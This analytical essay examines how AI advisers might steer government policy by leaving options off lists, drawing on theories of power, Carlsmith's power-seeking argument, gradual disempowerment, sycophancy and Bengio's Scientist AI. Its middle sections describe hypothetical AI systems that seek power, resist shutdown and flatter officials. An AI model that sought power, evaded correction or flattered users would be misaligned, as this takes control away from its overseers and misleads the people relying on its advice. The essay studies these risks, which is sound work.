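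Haas classifies groups whose members share causal beliefs but not values as disciplines and professions, and AI systems fit best in that category. The economics course for American judges is therefore a closer parallel to AI systems than the campaign to protect the ozone layer. The course seems to have changed rulings without any economist advising on them. This suggests looking for AI influence in what officials come to treat as relevant, as well as in whether they follow particular recommendations.

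### What AI systems lack and what they add

Human experts gained access to officials through their training and reputation, and some kept their influence by taking posts in ministries. An AI system gets access when a department buys it. If the department builds it into a template or a tool for checking submissions, it may become part of the office's routine, as Haas's experts did. But no staff member's career depends on the system's analysis of fisheries, and the British government wound down Redbox without having to defeat a faction that agreed with its output.

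Lemor (2026), in *The Death of Policy Process Theories?*, argues that four leading theories of the policy process are dying because they assume that people produce political information and that identifiable gatekeepers filter it. This conclusion is too strong for the mechanism Haas described, because an official who stops searching at the first acceptable option will do so no matter who wrote the list. The point about gatekeepers is stronger, because researchers could name the members of the ozone community and ask what each believed, but they can't interview the countless people whose writing and ratings shaped a model's behavior.

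AI systems are available at any time, unlike a scientific committee, which may meet a few times a year to answer a question that officials have already written. An official can consult a chatbot while still working out what the problem is, which is when experts seem to have the most influence. One system can also give thousands of officials much the same answer on the same day.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to study how uniform advice affects a community of researchers. Each simulated team makes a series of yes-or-no choices, and the value of one choice can depend on others. Transport policies can depend on each other in the same way. A rush-hour charge may work badly without extra buses, and extra buses may run empty without a charge, so a city that tries one change at a time may never discover that the two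 work well together. In each round of the simulation, a team can copy its most successful neighbour, change one of its own choices, or ask an AI system about the choices that suit computation.

When the AI system gave every team the same advice, the community benefited only if the problem divided into fairly separate parts and teams relied on AI only moderately. Otherwise the teams settled on similar strategies too early, and the community did worse in the long run. Having the system pick at random from several good recommendations helped only with problems that divided in this way. Tailoring the advice to each team's circumstances helped much more widely.

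The simulated system had no aims, and its recommendations were good within limits. The harm came from many teams following the same ones. The simulation may understate the danger for governments, because its teams always know how well their current strategy is working and whether a change would improve it, while ministries often don't. But ministries also face voters, courts and rival parties, any of which may push them away from a shared approach.

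### Whether unintended influence is power

In 1938 the philosopher Bertrand Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects". By this definition, neither an AI system without goals nor the engineer with the template has power. The definition separates power from accident, but it also treats two identical lists differently, because only an engineer who left out buses on purpose would have exercised power.

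The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz were less concerned with intention. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), they argued that people can exercise power by keeping a conflict off the agenda as well as by winning it. They counted anyone who "consciously or unconsciously" creates or reinforces barriers to public discussion of a conflict as having power. This could include the engineer with the template, but it is less clear that it includes the template itself, since they were writing about persons and groups.

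Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), added that people can exercise power by shaping what others want. He defined power over someone as affecting them in a way contrary to their interests. One of his examples was Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in Gary, Indiana, a city that U.S. Steel dominated. Gary was slow to control its pollution, and Crenson attributed this partly to the company's reputation, which discouraged people from raising the issue even when the company did nothing.

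Lukes's account gives two tests for AI advice. The first is whether the omission harmed anyone's interests. If buses would have worked worse than the bypass, leaving them out was not an exercise of power over the minister or the commuters. The second is whether someone could have acted differently, because Lukes connects power with responsibility. It makes little sense to blame a model for its training, but its developer could have tested for missing options and the ministry could have asked for a second list, so on this account they hold the power.

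Keith Dowding, building on Brian Barry's work, separates power from luck. People are lucky when they get what they want without having to do anything, and systematically lucky when their position in society makes this happen regularly. A construction company that wins contracts because the template lists only roads and tunnels is systematically lucky, even if it has never lobbied anyone. An AI system that wants nothing can't be lucky or unlucky, but if its omissions regularly favour one group, that group is systematically lucky. Auditors should therefore ask who gains from a skew even when nobody planned it.

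In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that, for practical purposes, an AI system's impact on people matters for ethics and safety whether or not the system can truly hold beliefs. The same reasoning applies to intentions, since the size of the effect on policy doesn't depend on whether anyone calls it power.

But the choice of definition can affect how people respond. If only intended effects count, a developer might search a model for hidden goals, find none and stop there, even if the model omits buses every time. The definition also affects who is responsible for the result. On Russell's account, nobody exercised power when the template produced a poor list, but on Lukes's account, the people who could have checked it did.

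### Power-seeking and gradual disempowerment

Intentions also matter because an adviser with a goal may resist correction. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes this point by contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He is concerned with AI systems that would try to gain and keep power, and would work against the people trying to stop them.

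Carlsmith's argument has six premises. (1) By 2070, it will be possible to build AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans and understand how power would help them. (2) There will be strong incentives to build them. (3) Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building systems that do but still look attractive to use. (4) Some systems will seek power on a scale that causes, say, more than $1 trillion in damage. (5) This power-seeking will grow until humanity has permanently lost control. (6) That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in 2022.

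He expects such behaviour mainly because power helps with almost any objective. A system that pursues the wrong objective therefore has a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. He contrasts this with a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. The fault may do serious harm, but the system isn't trying to take over more computers or prevent engineers from removing it.

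An AI adviser that always leaves out buses is more like this grid than like a system that seeks power. It is less dangerous than a power-seeking system for the reason Carlsmith gives, which is that it won't resist correction. But the omission may last longer than the fault in the grid, because everyone in a town notices when the electricity goes out, while a minister who never hears about an option doesn't know it is missing.

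Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose control without any AI system seeking power. They note that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States funded mainly by oil depend less on taxpayers and can be less responsive to them. If AI systems took over most human work, every government might be in a similar position. Competition would push companies and states to replace people even if they would rather not, and each loss of human influence would make the next harder to resist.

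Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who formally make the decisions but look to AI systems for which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. They also argue that society could drift away from human interests even if every system followed its instructions. This is the claim that advice can steer policy without seeking power, applied on a much larger scale.

Most of their argument, however, concerns labour and money, so evidence about option lists supports only a small part of it. A government could use AI for every briefing and still depend on its citizens for taxes. Or AI advice could have little effect on ministers while automation weakened workers' bargaining power.

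Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios of this kind include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the decline, in which people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence both policy and public opinion.

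Jedlička's objection is strong for changes that people can see, such as mass unemployment. It is weaker for missing options, because people don't protest when an option is left off a list they haven't read. Some groups will still notice omissions that affect them. A bus company will propose buses even if a chatbot doesn't, and a union will defend its members. The options most at risk are those with no organised supporters, such as a small change to school hours that would spread out the morning traffic.

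### Flattery, cover, rivals and accuracy

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. This limits their ability to steer officials but doesn't eliminate it. If a chatbot only repeated officials' own views, a minister who likes roads and one who likes buses would each hear that they were correct, so the flattery wouldn't push a whole government in one direction.

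Flattery can still change decisions, because a different adviser might have disagreed. Suppose 100 ministers initially favour a bypass. A frank adviser would talk 20 of them out of it, but a flattering chatbot would dissuade only 5, so 15 ministers would build a bypass they would otherwise have dropped. A chatbot also can't flatter an opinion that an official doesn't yet have. Officials without an opinion, who are the main concern of Haas's theory, will get whatever the system produces by default. Those whose questions hint at a tentative view may get a fully developed version of it in reply.

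The objection that officials use advice as political cover is stronger for AI than it was for human experts. An official can't easily keep replacing a scientific committee until one agrees, but can steer a chatbot's analysis by asking again, which takes seconds. If each answer has an independent one-in-five chance of supporting a policy, an official who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one supportive answer to quote.

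Advisers who provide cover may still supply a policy's details, as Haas noted. Cover also explains how officials treat options they already have in mind, but not where they got them. An official may have picked up an option from a chatbot weeks before asking for evidence to support it.

A third reason for doubt is that rival advisers correct each other. Haas observed that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the issue more than technical merit does. People who worry that experts have too much influence may welcome this, since it returns the choice to elected officials. Disagreement among AI systems could have the same effect, but only for options that at least one of them lists, and systems with correlated errors may all omit the same option. Human rivals provide better protection, unless the union, the opposition party and the ministry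 all start from the same chatbot's draft.

The most serious objection is that accurate analysis ought to change decisions. If an AI system finds a tumour that a doctor missed, the doctor should take notice, and so should a minister when a model shows that a bridge is unsafe. Steering, as the term is used here, includes such cases, so it can't be bad in itself.

Lange considers how far this deference should go. One view is that people should replace their own reasons with the verdict of any system that reliably outperforms them, since mixing in their own weaker judgement would only add mistakes. He rejects it, partly because a good record can make a system seem infallible and lead users to assume that it has already considered everything they know. He would have them treat its output as one reason among others. They would still defer to a reliable system by default, but would hold back in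 four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees
- the user has a reason that the system probably didn't consider

This is sensible advice for questions with checkable answers, but a list of policy options has no answer to check it against. An official therefore could not judge whether a system's lists are complete from its record on facts and forecasts, however excellent. Weighing the output as one reason among others would not reveal a missing option either, if none of the reasons mentions it.

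### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Some researchers hope to avoid the dangers of AI goals by building systems that have none. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed one such design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain the world without pursuing any objective in it. When users asked how likely a statement was to be true, it would answer with a probability.

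Scientist AI would learn differently from ordinary language models, which learn to imitate what people write, including their goals and deceptions. Its developers would first convert a sentence such as "the bypass will end congestion" into a record that a certain person made this claim on a certain date. The system would then estimate whether the claim itself was true, treating the person's motives as one possible explanation for the claim. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule that training must never reward the system for what happens after people use its answers. A system trained this way should have no stake in which policy a minister chooses.

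They also prove, given certain assumptions, an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous system by accident. The limit is the share of dangerous systems among those that fit the training data equally well, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. If one in a million were dangerous, and training could increase that share at most 100 times, the chance would be no more than 1 in 10,000. They expect the share to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors, which are very unlikely to arise by chance.

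An engineer whose template leaves out buses can omit them without coordinating with anyone. Bengio and colleagues' proof does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or cases in which someone has skewed the data or the starting assumptions. They call an answer "honest" if it reflects the data and not a wish to influence anyone, so an honest answer can be wrong. Their design would rule out an adviser who wants power or has a policy aim, but it would not rule out the engineer's kind of mistake.

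Selection would also continue, because someone has to choose the questions. A minister who asks whether a bypass would shorten journeys by ten minutes might get a well-founded estimate of 70% and never learn that buses would do better. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes relevant considerations. Users could inspect these, which is an advantage over getting only a number, but they would still have to notice any that were missing.

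Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 proposal that answers affect the world through the people who act on them, and that some predictions make themselves true. Suppose 100 cities are waiting to see how many others will introduce a rush-hour charge for drivers. If the forecast is 80, most of them join in and about 80 introduce the charge. If the forecast is 10, most hold back and about 10 do. Both forecasts are accurate, so an honest forecaster could give either one. Bengio and colleagues would have a separate program choose between them using explicit, audited criteria. This would make the basis for the choice public, but whoever wrote the criteria would be deciding how many cities charged drivers.

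### Developers' rules and the honest broker

In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI already forbids them to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. A model that followed this rule would not leave out buses in order to promote roads, but a model with no agenda could leave them out every time without breaking the rule. OpenAI also asks its models to be objective and to present relevant viewpoints. This covers more omissions, although a model can present only the viewpoints it generates.

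Anthropic focuses more on unintended effects. In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, it asks them to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting their own views and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. One reason it gives is that a model that nudges its many users could affect society far more than one person doing the same. These instructions may reduce the influence of a model's opinions, but they work best for officials with the time and knowledge to think independently, who need the least protection. Advice to think for oneself may also achieve little if it is as general as the warnings about bias that failed in experiments.

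Roger Pielke Jr., in *The Honest Broker* (2007), offers a standard that applies to the list of options. He compares an adviser to someone helping a visitor find a place to eat. An issue advocate recommends a particular restaurant, while an honest broker provides information about all of them and lets the visitor choose. The honest broker tries to expand or at least clarify the range of choice, and the advocate tries to narrow it. Pielke also warns about advocates who present their preferences as if the science required them.

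This would address the engineer's mistake whatever caused it, because the test is how much choice the minister has, not what the engineer wanted. AI systems could make this test much easier to meet. A model can produce 30 options in a minute, and asking it to take several points of view broadens the list. But someone still has to decide what counts as a separate option and which ones are workable. A longer list also helps only if the minister reads it. If the bypass is second and the buses are fourteenth, a minister who stops at the first acceptable option will still build the bypass. Shuffling the options for each reader would at least keep the order from always favoring the same one.

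Pielke thought that honest brokering usually takes a group of people with different expertise and views, because one person can rarely cover all the options fairly. A chatbot can write in the voices of such a group, but the same model produces every voice. A department could get closer to what Pielke had in mind by asking civil servants, outside groups and a model to list options independently, and then giving the minister every option from all the lists.
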